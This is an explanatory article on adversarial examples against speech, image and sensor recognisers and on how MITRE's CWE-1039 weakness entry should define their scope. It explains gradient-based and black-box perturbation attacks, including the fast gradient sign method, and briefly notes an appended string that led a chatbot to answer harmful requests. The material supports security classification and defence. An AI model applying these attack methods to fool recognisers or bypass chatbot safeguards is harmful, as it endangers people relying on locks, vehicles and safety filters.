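# Adversarial examples in speech recognition and other sensors, and how a software weakness entry should cover them

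## Recognition systems, adversarial examples and the catalogue of software weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or altered so that a machine misidentifies it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier then puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have misled speech recognisers, face recognition systems and the laser scanners of self-driving cars in comparable ways. Products that contain such systems unlock doors, approve payments and steer vehicles. *CWE-1039*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, has covered such failures since 2018. (MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the United States government.) The entry gives images and audio as its examples, and it is unclear how far it extends beyond them.

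A recogniser is a system that assigns a meaning to an input, such as a word to a stretch of sound, a name to a face, or a type of object to part of an image. Most recognisers today are built with machine learning. To build one for road signs, developers collect thousands of labelled photographs rather than write rules for what a Stop sign looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function (millions or billions of numbers in a large neural network) until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained function divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, which only roughly match the regions a person would draw. The mismatch does little harm as long as new inputs resemble the training photographs, but it matters a great deal when someone deliberately looks for inputs that the function and a person would label differently.

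### From a spoken command to an action

Saying "unlock the front door" to a voice assistant takes about a second and a half. The voice makes the air pressure at the device rise and fall, which pushes a thin membrane in the microphone back and forth. The microphone turns this movement into a varying voltage.

Anyone who can make a sound in the room can interfere at this point, with a loudspeaker or a video on a nearby phone. An attack played through a loudspeaker into a microphone is called an over-the-air attack, and it has to still work after the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone have altered the sound. An attacker can also exploit the microphone itself through signal injection, which makes a sensor output a signal that is not present in its surroundings in the form the sensor should measure. The recording may then contain speech that nobody in the room could have heard.

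A converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second, and stores each measurement as a whole number. The command is now a list of about 24,000 numbers, called samples. Some services accept audio in this form, as an uploaded file or a voice message. An attacker who can submit a file can set every sample exactly, because the audio doesn't pass through a room or a microphone.

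Many recognisers work on features calculated from the samples. Software first cuts the list of samples into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. The features are the amounts of energy each window holds in each of perhaps 80 frequency bands, so a second and a half of speech gives roughly 150 windows and about 12,000 features. The calculation deliberately discards information, because two people's recordings of the same word differ in many details that have nothing to do with the word. An attacker seldom alters the features directly but can exploit this loss, because sounds that a listener can easily tell apart may produce nearly the same features.

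A neural network uses the features to calculate how probable each letter or word fragment is at each moment, and a search procedure selects the most probable sequence as the transcript. An adversarial example takes effect at this stage, where features from a clip of music may produce the transcript "unlock the front door".

Last, ordinary software compares the transcript with the commands that the assistant supports, finds the lock and sends it a message. (A speech language model, which takes sound directly as input and can follow spoken instructions, merges several of these stages.) The flaws in this last stage are older kinds of software flaw. If a stranger shouts the command through an open window and the door unlocks, the recogniser has transcribed the command correctly, but the product lacks a check on who spoke. An adversarial example can also open the door, so the outcome of an attack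 does not reliably show which flaw allowed it.

### What makes an input adversarial

The standard example is a road sign, which MITRE takes from a 2017 paper by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. Minor changes to an image of a Stop sign left it recognisable to people, but the classifier labelled it a Yield sign. An attacker could make such changes to a physical sign with paint or stickers, and a self-driving car that relied on the classifier might then fail to stop.

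The example works only because the sign is still a Stop sign. If the attacker replaced it with a Yield sign, the classifier would be right to output "Yield". The standard of correctness therefore has to come from outside the classifier, and for images and speech it is usually the judgement of a person who looks or listens. Other inputs need a different standard. When an attacker alters a malicious program to evade a malware detector, the program must still run and do its damage, but how it looks to a person hardly matters.

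Write x for the original input, f for the recogniser and δ for the perturbation, which is the change that the attacker adds. The adversarial example is then x + δ. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. If f(x) was correct, the attacker needs only

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, t, and usually at the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

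Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. One measure counts the pixels that differ, and another takes the largest change to any single pixel. Both are convenient approximations of what a person would notice. The definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be small. An attacker can also build an input from scratch, such as a burst of noise that a recogniser transcribes as a command, in which case there is no original x to measure from.

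An attack that makes a recognition system read a "Stop" sign as anything else is untargeted, and one that makes it read the sign as "Yield" is targeted. The two kinds of attack differ more in speech recognition. Anyone can garble a command with noise, which is usually just a nuisance, but an attacker who wants to open a voice-controlled door needs the system to produce one particular transcript out of an enormous number of possible ones.

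How the attacker finds δ depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel or audio sample to make the wanted answer more probable. The attacker takes a small step along the gradient, recalculates it, and repeats until the model gives that answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but may be able to send inputs to the system and use its outputs to improve δ by trial and error. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model for the same task, attack it with white-box methods, and try the result on the target. This second approach depends on transfer, which means that an adversarial example built for one model also works on another.

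An attack can be both "white-box", which describes what the attacker knows, and "over-the-air", which describes how the attack reaches the system. For example, an attacker may know every parameter of a speech recogniser but still have to play the audio through a loudspeaker across a noisy room.

### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses

Security practitioners keep two public lists of flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies vulnerabilities in particular products. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), the catalogue that contains CWE-1039, describes the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. It defines a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product, which someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.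 A single weakness in CWE can therefore be the root cause of many CVE records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors CWE, and MITRE maintains it.

The familiar case is the buffer overflow. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for some data. A code sample in MITRE's *CWE-787* reserves room for three identification numbers and then stores four. The fourth lands in memory intended for something else, and an attacker who controls what the program writes there may be able to make it run the attacker's code. The general mistake is a weakness. If an attacker can trigger it over the network in a particular mail server, up to a particular version, that server has a vulnerability, which can receive a CVE number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, add a more concrete level, the individual computer that runs the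 faulty version. They also point out that CWE's own rules don't settle whether code can have a weakness when circumstances prevent any harm, for instance because the program can never reach the faulty line.

MITRE leads the CVE Program but delegates the assignment of numbers to partner organisations, many of them software vendors. The first numbers date from 1999, when the program covered about 1,500 vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025), there are now 480 partners, and the program published 46,959 records in the preceding year. The program has no strict definition of a vulnerability. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue must count as one if the product's owner considers it one. It should count if the numbering partner determines that it violates the product's security policy, and it may count if someone reports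 a harmful effect. A speech recogniser's susceptibility to adversarial examples can therefore receive a CVE number under these rules, but much depends on whether the vendor considers it a vulnerability.

In *Vulnerability*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security response group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term more generally as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Software defects can cause a vulnerability, but so can design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment.

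Spring and colleagues apply this to the road sign, arguing that machine learning systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on Stop signs before self-driving cars existed. A classifier of that time could have made the same error, but no vehicle depended on its output. The policy in such cases is mostly implicit. For example, the owner of a voice-controlled lock assumes that only the household can open the door and sees no need to write that down. By contrast, an altered picture that makes photo album software file a cat under "dogs" breaks no policy that its owner is likely to care about.

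Analysts connect the two lists by matching each CVE record to the CWE entry that best describes its cause. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* warns them not to confuse a mistake, such as "improper bounds check", with its effect, such as "execute malicious code". If a record stated that an attacker could open a smart lock by playing a song, it would describe only an effect. The cause might be a recogniser that transcribes the song as a command, the absence of any check on the speaker, or both, and the analyst would have to find out which before choosing an entry.

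CWE sorts its weaknesses into four levels of abstraction, defined in MITRE's *CWE Glossary*. The hierarchy leading down to one common kind of buffer overflow includes an entry at every level.

| Level | What distinguishes it | The buffer overflow case |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A theme so general that nothing stands above it | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime |
| Class | A very abstract description, typically independent of any language or technology | CWE-118, Incorrect Access of Indexable Resource, and under it CWE-119, on operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer |
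| Base | Enough detail to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write |
| Variant | A tie to a certain type of product, usually a language or technology | CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow |

MITRE labels both class entries, *CWE-118* and *CWE-119*, as discouraged for use in CVE records. Base entries give developers something to act on, such as a rule to check the length of the data before copying it. MITRE therefore prefers base and variant entries and permits a class only where no accurate entry exists below it. It also advises analysts to avoid the phrase "buffer overflow" where they can, because some people use it to mean a write past the end of a buffer and others use it for any read or write outside the buffer in either direction.

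### CWE-1039 in version 5.0

MITRE released version 5.0 of the catalogue on 28 October 2026. It holds 956 weaknesses among its 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CWE-1039 is titled "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism". It covers products that use "an automated mechanism such as machine learning" to recognise complex inputs, for example images or audio, as a particular concept or category. Such a product has the weakness if it fails to "properly detect or handle" inputs that someone has modified or constructed to make the mechanism recognise the wrong concept.

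The words "such as" in the description mean that it also covers recognisers that developers programmed by hand. "Constructed" extends it to inputs that an attacker built from scratch, although the title refers only to perturbations. The description does not limit how large or how audible a change may be. "Detect or handle" allows a product's model to err if another part of the product catches the error or makes it harmless. MITRE does not define "complex", the most important word in the description.

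Version 5.0 adds a field, "Technical Nuance", that lists four targeted technologies: automated speech recognition, automated image recognition, automated cyber defence, and a combined item for chatbots, large language models and generative AI. MITRE adds that the list is not necessarily complete. Speech and image recognisers usually get their input from a microphone or a camera. The other two items usually don't depend on sensors, since cyber defence products typically classify files or network traffic and chatbots mostly receive text.

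The entry's two worked examples divide the same way. One is the Stop sign, and the other is a string of characters that researchers added to a chatbot question to get an answer to a harmful request. MITRE does not explain what "incorrect concept" the chatbot has detected in that case, and the answer is not obvious. The entry has no worked example for sound, though two of its references are papers on attacks against speech recognition.

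The consequences MITRE lists are broader than its description of the weakness. The main consequence fits the description well. Where a product uses classifications for security-critical decisions, a wrong classification can lead to a wrong decision and perhaps give an attacker excess privileges. But MITRE also lists membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, and this can succeed even when every answer the recogniser gives is correct.

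CWE-1039 is a class with two parents, both pillars. The first is Protection Mechanism Failure, which MITRE's *CWE-693* applies to products that lack a sufficient defence against directed attacks or use one incorrectly. On that reading, the car's weakness is that nothing guards it against the altered sign. The second is Incorrect Comparison, which MITRE's *CWE-697* applies to products that compare two things in a security-relevant context and get the comparison wrong. Its first example is code that treats two trucks as identical because it does not check the year of manufacture. This parent fits a face reader fairly well, since that product compares a face with a stored record. It fits a speech recogniser less well, because a transcript is not obviously the result of comparing two things. MITRE is undecided about the placement, and says in a note in the entry that CWE-1039 may belong beside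 CWE-704, which covers incorrect conversion between data types.

CWE-1039 has no child entries, so there is no base-level entry under it that names a narrower mistake and points to specific ways of finding and preventing it, as Out-of-bounds Write does. For that reason MITRE marks CWE-1039 "allowed with review". Analysts may map a CVE record to it in limited situations, after a careful search for the original mistake and when no better entry is available. Out-of-bounds Write carried the same label in version 4.20, so the label alone does not indicate a problem with an entry. MITRE's rationale for CWE-1039, however, says that this part of the hierarchy lacks low-level coverage, and suggests that the cause may be too little research on how to classify such weaknesses.

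Outside readers noticed early how general CWE-1039 is. In 2020, Spring and colleagues noted that either a learning algorithm or a single trained model could be an example of it. They also compared the entry with a list, by researchers from Microsoft and Harvard, of eleven ways an adversary can make machine learning fail, and found that it matched one of them, the perturbation attack. MITRE has since revised the entry several times but has not added more specific entries beneath it.

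An entry limited to images would leave out the voice-controlled lock and every other product in which a similar learned function takes its input from a microphone, laser scanner or other sensor. But if the entry covered any input, it would include every file, protocol message and text string that software misreads, and would give developers no more guidance than CWE's existing entry on improper input validation.

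## Four views of where the flaw lies

How far CWE-1039 should extend depends on what mistake lies behind a misrecognition, and writers on the subject have given four answers. On the algorithm view, the flaw is in the learning method, whatever kind of input the product takes. On the recognition view, it is in how products recognise complex inputs such as images and sound. On the sensor view, the mistake is to trust what a physical sensor reports. On the threat-model view, a misrecognition is a security matter only where a realistic attacker can use it to break a stated policy. Few of these writers had the CWE entry in mind, and some hold two of the views at once.

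### The learning method

In March 2020 CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each reducing the error a little. CERT/CC's notes normally concern particular products, but this one covers every neural network trained this way. CERT/CC called the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm", notified no vendors and left the severity fields blank.

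The note includes a formal definition. Let x be an input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L a penalty for wrong outputs. Ideally, training would find the parameters with the lowest average penalty, where E stands for the average over inputs and their labels:

θ\* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E[L(f(θ, x), y)].

For a neural network, this minimum is often impractical to compute, so gradient descent is used to find a good enough approximation, θ̂. CERT/CC claims that an attacker can then manipulate the fitted network, f(θ̂, ·). If the network gives x the label y, one can find another input x′ that differs from x by less than an arbitrary amount ε and gets an arbitrarily different label y′.

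This view is attractive because it explains several different failures with one cause. CERT/CC's examples are a speech recogniser that transcribes a clip as whatever the attacker chooses, a face recogniser misled by eyeglass frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road. These products have different tasks and sensors, but CERT/CC traces all three failures to the way developers fitted a function to data. If that is right, a catalogue that sorted the cases by sensor would list the same mistake more than once.

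Read literally, though, the definition is either false or trivial. A neural network's outputs change continuously with its input, so if it scores label y highest for x by any margin, every input within some small distance of x also gets label y. No attacker can succeed when ε is smaller than that distance. If the attacker may instead choose x, they can pick an input right beside the border between two labels, but every classifier has such borders, including a thermostat that switches on at 20 degrees. Adversarial examples are worrying because, for many ordinary photographs and recordings, the border is so close that a person wouldn't notice the change needed to cross it. Only experiments on each kind of input can establish that.

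The definition also does not rely on gradient descent, so it would apply equally to a network whose parameters came from some other procedure. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a 2022 workshop saw attacks on neural networks as partly an elaboration of attacks on older kinds of machine learning. They traced these flaws to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. The algorithm view is therefore more plausible as a claim about learning from examples than about a particular training procedure.

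Three of the four people who wrote the note returned to the subject later in 2020, in the paper by Spring and colleagues. They ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, and they start from cryptography, where security practitioners already accept that an algorithm can be vulnerable. MD5, for example, computes a short fingerprint of a file. It is unsafe because an attacker can make two different files with the same fingerprint, and this flaw has a CVE number. Any protocol that depends on MD5 for security inherits the flaw, as does any program that implements the protocol.

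The CVE rules of the time called for one shared number when nobody could use a specification securely. If a secure way existed, each product that failed to follow it got its own number. Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to store fractions approximately, has well-known errors, but programmers know how to keep them from doing harm, so the fault lies with the individual program. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they concluded that VU#425163 should get a single number under a strict reading of the rules, as MD5's flaw does.

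Spring and colleagues then try to score the flaw on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs from 0 to 10 and on which scorers assume the reasonable worst case. An attacker might cause the error over a network with an automated tool, without logging in or needing any action by a user. The error might spread from the model to the car that contains it, and the car might crash. Even assuming that no confidential data leaks, the score is 10.0. They do not think this score is reasonable, and suspect that the scale is at fault. An algorithm has so many uses that its "reasonable" worst case is hard to determine.

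Several of the paper's authors and other CERT/CC analysts felt that the flaw belonged in CWE and should not have a CVE number. Nobody owns gradient descent in the way a standards body owns the MD5 specification, so nobody is responsible for repairing it. Many trained models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to fix every flaw with a CVE number promptly, but the only known remedy was to surround the model with other safeguards. The comparison with MD5 is weakest here, because a developer who learns that MD5 is broken can switch to another fingerprinting method and keep the rest of the design, but has no equally good replacement for gradient descent. The paper ends without recommending for or against a CVE number.

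Assigning CVE numbers to individual trained models would avoid some of these difficulties. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two popular person detectors. A notice about one of these detectors could give specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed shirt. But in 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE number.

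NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the same fact, that all models are susceptible, but concludes instead that a CVE number for one of them gives its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run many of these models, compares the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a search box. The database runs the commands as designed, and the mistake is in the application that passed them on. In NVIDIA's view, a model that misreads an altered Stop sign is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and the application should have detected or limited the hostile input.

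This comparison understates the model's part in the failure. A database that runs a hostile command is following its specification, but a classifier that reads a Stop sign as a speed limit is doing the opposite of what its developers trained it to do. Developers know how to keep a user's text apart from database commands, but an application that had to recognise an altered sign would need to do much of what the classifier failed to do. At least one vendor has repaired the model itself. Spring and colleagues cite a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face recognition system, that Apple said it had fixed by improving the machine learning models. NVIDIA's argument works better against assigning CVE numbers to models than against the algorithm view, because a property that all models share is well suited to a catalogue of weakness types.

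### The recognition of complex inputs

CWE-1039 is the main text for the recognition view, but MITRE doesn't explain the phrase "complex data inputs" in the entry or in its separate note on AI weaknesses. The CWE Program (2025) thanks the AI Working Group, which advises on such entries, in an announcement but doesn't discuss the scope of CWE-1039 there either, so readers have to infer the reasoning from the entry's wording.

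One likely reason is that a developer can write down what counts as a valid date, and a program can check a date against that rule. Nobody can write a rule that separates every recording of "unlock the front door" from every other sound, so developers use a recogniser instead. A tester can find where a program misreads a date by comparing it with the specification, but a developer who uses a recogniser relies on a function whose errors nobody can list in advance. Images and speech share this difficulty, whether the developer trained the recogniser or programmed it by hand.

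MITRE's general approach to classification supports the same view. According to a note in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category MITRE added to the catalogue in April 2026, CWE describes most weaknesses in terms of potentially insecure "behavior", whether this comes from design, code, configuration or data. By that standard, a hand-programmed speech recogniser that mistakes noise for a command has the same weakness as a trained one, and the training method is one possible cause of the behaviour.

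The entry does not keep to this consistently. MITRE also describes the weakness as "the result of choices made during optimization", and says that inadequate training data can introduce it into the algorithm. Both statements would suit VU#425163 better than they suit a hand-programmed recogniser. The range of products has also widened. In MITRE's version of February 2024, the targeted technologies were speech and image recognition only, and the sole example was an altered road sign or road marking. MITRE later added cyber defence products and chatbots without changing the phrase about complex inputs.

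More fundamentally, the description covers what the attacker does and what goes wrong, but includes little about what the developer did wrong. Out-of-bounds Write names an avoidable act, whereas "does not properly detect or handle" implies only that the developer should have done better. MITRE partly concedes this in its April 2026 note, calling it "still difficult" to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

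### Trust in the sensor

Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu, in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (2018), place the flaw earlier, before a recogniser receives any data. Engineers design a sensor to convert one physical quantity into an electrical signal, but its parts respond to other influences too. For example, a chip that measures acceleration contains a tiny mass on springs, and sound of the right pitch can shake the mass while the device lies still. The software then receives a measurement of movement that never happened. Fu and Xu call this a transduction attack. They argue that designers have been wrong to let software trust sensor output, and that a system should tolerate false readings.

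Chen Yan and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (2020). They treat a sensor as a chain of stages, such as a membrane, an amplifier, a filter and a converter. Engineers already describe each stage by a transfer function, which gives its output for a given input. Yan and colleagues add a term for whatever an attacker injects at that stage. In simplified form, stage i produces

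s<sub>i</sub> = H<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i−1</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>),

where s<sub>i−1</sub> is the signal from the stage before, H<sub>i</sub> is the transfer function and a<sub>i</sub> is the attacker's contribution. When every a<sub>i</sub> is zero, the sensor reports its surroundings as accurately as its design allows.

This can defeat even a perfect recogniser. Suppose a converter measures a voltage 16,000 times a second and has no filter in front of it. A tone of 15,000 hertz can then produce exactly the same samples as a tone of 1,000 hertz, because the voltage completes almost one full cycle between measurements. Software that receives only the samples cannot tell the two tones apart, however well its developers trained it. The remedy has to come from outside the software, for example from a filter before the converter or a second sensor of a different kind.

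The same notation shows what the sensor view leaves out. When a recogniser transcribes a song as "unlock the front door", every a<sub>i</sub> may be zero, because the perturbation is part of the sound in the room and the microphone reports that sound accurately. A camera that photographs a Stop sign with stickers on it is also accurate. Fu and Xu were not trying to explain such cases, and their argument does not require a recogniser, since false readings could also mislead a thermostat or a medical device. Their argument challenges CWE-1039 in a different way. If someone opens a voice-controlled lock by making its microphone report speech that nobody could have heard, an analyst who blames the recogniser has probably chosen the wrong entry.

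### A realistic attacker and a policy to break

Justin Gilmer and colleagues doubt that much of the research on adversarial examples concerns security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), they argue that most papers on defences study an abstract game in which the attacker may make only a tiny change to an input that somebody else chose. The papers seldom identify a real attacker who would face that restriction. Someone who wants a car to miss a Stop sign could simply cover the sign or knock it over. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind can also knock them over.

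Spring and colleagues make a similar objection based on computer security practice. A computer usually either lets a person change a file or does not, so an attacker who can alter an uploaded recording at all can normally replace all of it. A researcher who assumes a limit on the size of the change should therefore explain why, for example because a guard would notice a larger one. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), add that attackers in practice mostly defeat machine learning products with simple tricks, and that security teams therefore give more elaborate attacks low priority.

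The objection is only partly convincing for speech. A burglar whom nobody will overhear can simply shout the command to open a voice-controlled door, and does not need an adversarial example. But if the owner is at home, the burglar needs a sound that the owner will ignore. The burglar then has a practical reason to limit the perturbation, but only enough to avoid making the owner suspicious, which may allow much larger changes than the barely audible ones that researchers often study.

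The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the part of Carnegie Mellon University to which CERT/CC belongs, uses an example to show that whether a model's error is a security problem depends on policy. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* describes a model that counts people in video frames and sometimes misses a person in a winter hat. At a door that requires a badge and a PIN, the miss is a security problem, because an intruder in a hat can slip in behind an authorised person. A pharmacy chain might use the same model to count customers in a queue and plan its staffing. Its policy is to protect the count from outsiders and keep customers' identities private, and missing a customer violates neither rule. The chain may worry that the model undercounts in colder regions, but that is a concern about robustness (how reliably the model works when conditions change).

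SEI then supposes that an adversary designs a hat to fool the model. The hat causes a security violation at the door but is still only a robustness concern in the shop, so the wearer's intention makes no difference to the classification. Conversely, a logging feature that saves a picture of each person counted helps the door's operators audit entries but would violate the policy in the pharmacy.

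Musser and colleagues point out that it is hard to distinguish a worrying attack on a face recogniser from an ordinary act such as putting on sunglasses. The threat-model view helps here too, because it makes the answer depend on the product's purpose. Sunglasses that stop a phone from unlocking for its owner are a nuisance, but a watchlist camera fails at its purpose if a banned visitor can get past it by wearing them.

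This is hard to dispute as an account of vulnerabilities, since CERT/CC's definition already refers to a policy, but it is less conclusive about weaknesses. SEI calls the trouble with hats a "weakness in the ML model" before it considers either policy. Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos, two of the three people who wrote SEI's comments, also helped to write VU#425163. The two positions are compatible, because a flaw may be present in every trained network and matter to security in only some of them. The threat-model view is still relevant to CWE, because an entry that applied to every misled recogniser would wrongly imply that the designer of the pharmacy's counter had made a security mistake.

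### Where NIST, the CVE Program and Microsoft stand

SEI addressed its comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a draft taxonomy of attacks, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). Four of the draft's five authors worked at MITRE. SEI asked NIST to tie attacks to security policies and to look beyond the model to the sensors, data processing and monitoring around it. NIST has since replaced the draft. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

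The taxonomy gives the attacker a central place, as the threat-model view recommends. But it classifies attacks, whereas CWE classifies mistakes, so it does not identify which part of a product is at fault. Vassilev has also told audiences that no system can maximise both accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples, and that organisations must set priorities according to the system and its use. If so, some misrecognitions result from a reasonable compromise, and it would be unfair to call them the developer's mistake.

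The CVE Program tends to place the flaw in the application. It published guidance on numbering AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025, and its AI working group later drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group thinks most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. The CVE Program also tells participants in a pilot on using AI to assess flaws not to assign a number where the only exposed installations lack "meaningful real-world security relevance". This instruction is close to the threat-model view, although it covers software in general. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it still unclear whether the program is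 ready to capture AI-related vulnerabilities adequately.

Microsoft accepts that a misled recogniser can be a vulnerability. Its severity classification for AI systems includes input perturbation, but only for systems that people use to make decisions, which would exclude most photo albums. In April 2025 a CVE record appeared for a spoofing flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint. It is the most recent of six CVE records that a public database lists under MITRE's CWE-1039. The record concerns a finished product with a clear policy that only the owner may sign in. NVIDIA could accept the record because the CVE number is assigned to an application. Someone who thinks the flaw lies in the algorithm could also accept it, as one instance of a much more widespread flaw.

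### Where the views part

The disagreements become plainer when each view is applied to particular cases.

| Case | Algorithm view | Recognition view | Sensor view | Threat-model view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained recogniser transcribes a song as a command, and a door opens | Flaw | Flaw | No flaw, as the microphone is accurate | Flaw, if a burglar could really do it |
| A microphone turns sound too high for people to hear into a spoken command, and a door opens | No flaw | Probably no flaw, as the recogniser identifies the words correctly | Flaw | Flaw, if a burglar could really do it |
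| A trained model approves a bad loan after the applicant slightly shifts a few of twelve figures | Flaw | Doubtful, as twelve figures are hardly complex | No flaw | Flaw, if applicants can shift the figures |
| A hand-programmed fingerprint reader accepts a printed pattern as the owner's finger | No flaw | Flaw | No flaw, if the sensor reports the pattern accurately | Flaw, if the reader protects something |
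| Trained photo album software files an altered picture of a cat under "dogs" | Flaw | Flaw | No flaw | No flaw |

Several of these differences depend on facts, so definitions alone won't resolve them. The algorithm view assumes that attacks on speech and on images exploit the same property of trained functions. A speech recogniser produces a sequence of words, whereas an image classifier typically chooses one label for the whole picture. If the same attack method works on both despite this difference, an entry for images alone would be arbitrary, but the case for one shared entry is weaker if speech needs a fundamentally different attack.

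Success against real products matters most under the threat-model view. An attack that needs the model's parameters and a direct connection to its input may never threaten a real user. An attack that works through a loudspeaker, on a product whose internals the attacker has never seen, would answer much of Gilmer and colleagues' objection. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that most attacks on AI systems had taken place in research settings, but they expected attackers to follow wherever they could gain money or strategic advantage.

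The sensor's role in these attacks is also debatable. Some attacks on voice assistants exploit errors in the recogniser and others exploit errors in the microphone, and developers need different remedies for each. If a typical attack exploits both, an entry that covers only recognisers would leave out half of the problem.

Other sensors offer a way to test the recognition view. If laser scanners, radar and fingerprint readers failed in the same way as cameras and microphones, the phrase "complex data inputs" would describe a real category of products. The phrase would be less useful if each sensor failed in its own way, or if the same failures occurred just as readily in a model that reads twelve numbers from a loan application.

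CERT/CC and MITRE give different impressions of how well adversarial examples can be prevented. In 2020, CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended training on adversarial examples together with ordinary layers of defence. MITRE now lists seven mitigations, including using several models at once and falling back on human judgement when the recogniser is uncertain. With reliable methods, MITRE could write base-level entries that name the missing safeguard. Without them, the avoidable mistake may be letting a recogniser open the door without any other check, which is the product designer's decision whatever the learning method.

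The scope of the entry depends on all five of these matters. If the same mechanism causes the flaw in every trained model, that would favour an entry defined by the learning method, without singling out sound or images. An entry for sensory input needs evidence that systems that recognise images, sounds and other physical signals fail differently from other software that misreads its input.

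## Does an attack on speech work like an attack on an image?

Attacks on speech recognisers grew out of attacks on image classifiers. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) adapted a method that searches for a small change to a picture so that it worked on recordings, using a measure of error suited to sentences. The shared method gives the algorithm view only limited support, because the same kind of search can push almost any smooth function towards a chosen output if the input may change enough. Researchers were surprised by how little an image had to change. A similar finding for speech could have the same cause or a different one.

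### A small change to every pixel

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied the basic targeted attack, which looks for the smallest δ that makes f(x + δ) equal a chosen wrong label t. They measured δ by ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and kept every pixel value between 0 and 1. A gradient search cannot solve this problem directly, because the label f(x + δ) doesn't change smoothly with δ but stays constant and then jumps. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of two smoother quantities, the size of δ and a penalty for not outputting t, and adjusted the weight until they found a small change that worked.

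"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported adversarial examples that were hard to tell from the original for every image and network tested. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified every altered photograph in one set as an "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In a test on handwritten digits, the adversarial changes caused every digit to be misclassified, while random noise some sixteen times as large still left about half correctly classified. Some of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors were not specific to a single network.

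Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples work because tiny changes to a model's many inputs can add up to a large change in its output. Suppose a model scores a colour photograph by multiplying each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who moves every pixel value by 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

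A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves much like one in the neighbourhood of a given image. If so, an attacker can calculate a good perturbation in a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y)).

J is the penalty that developers minimise in training, and it depends on the network's parameters θ, the image x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> J shows how the penalty would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far every pixel value moves. The result is the perturbation δ. This version is untargeted because it only makes the correct answer less probable. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wanted label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

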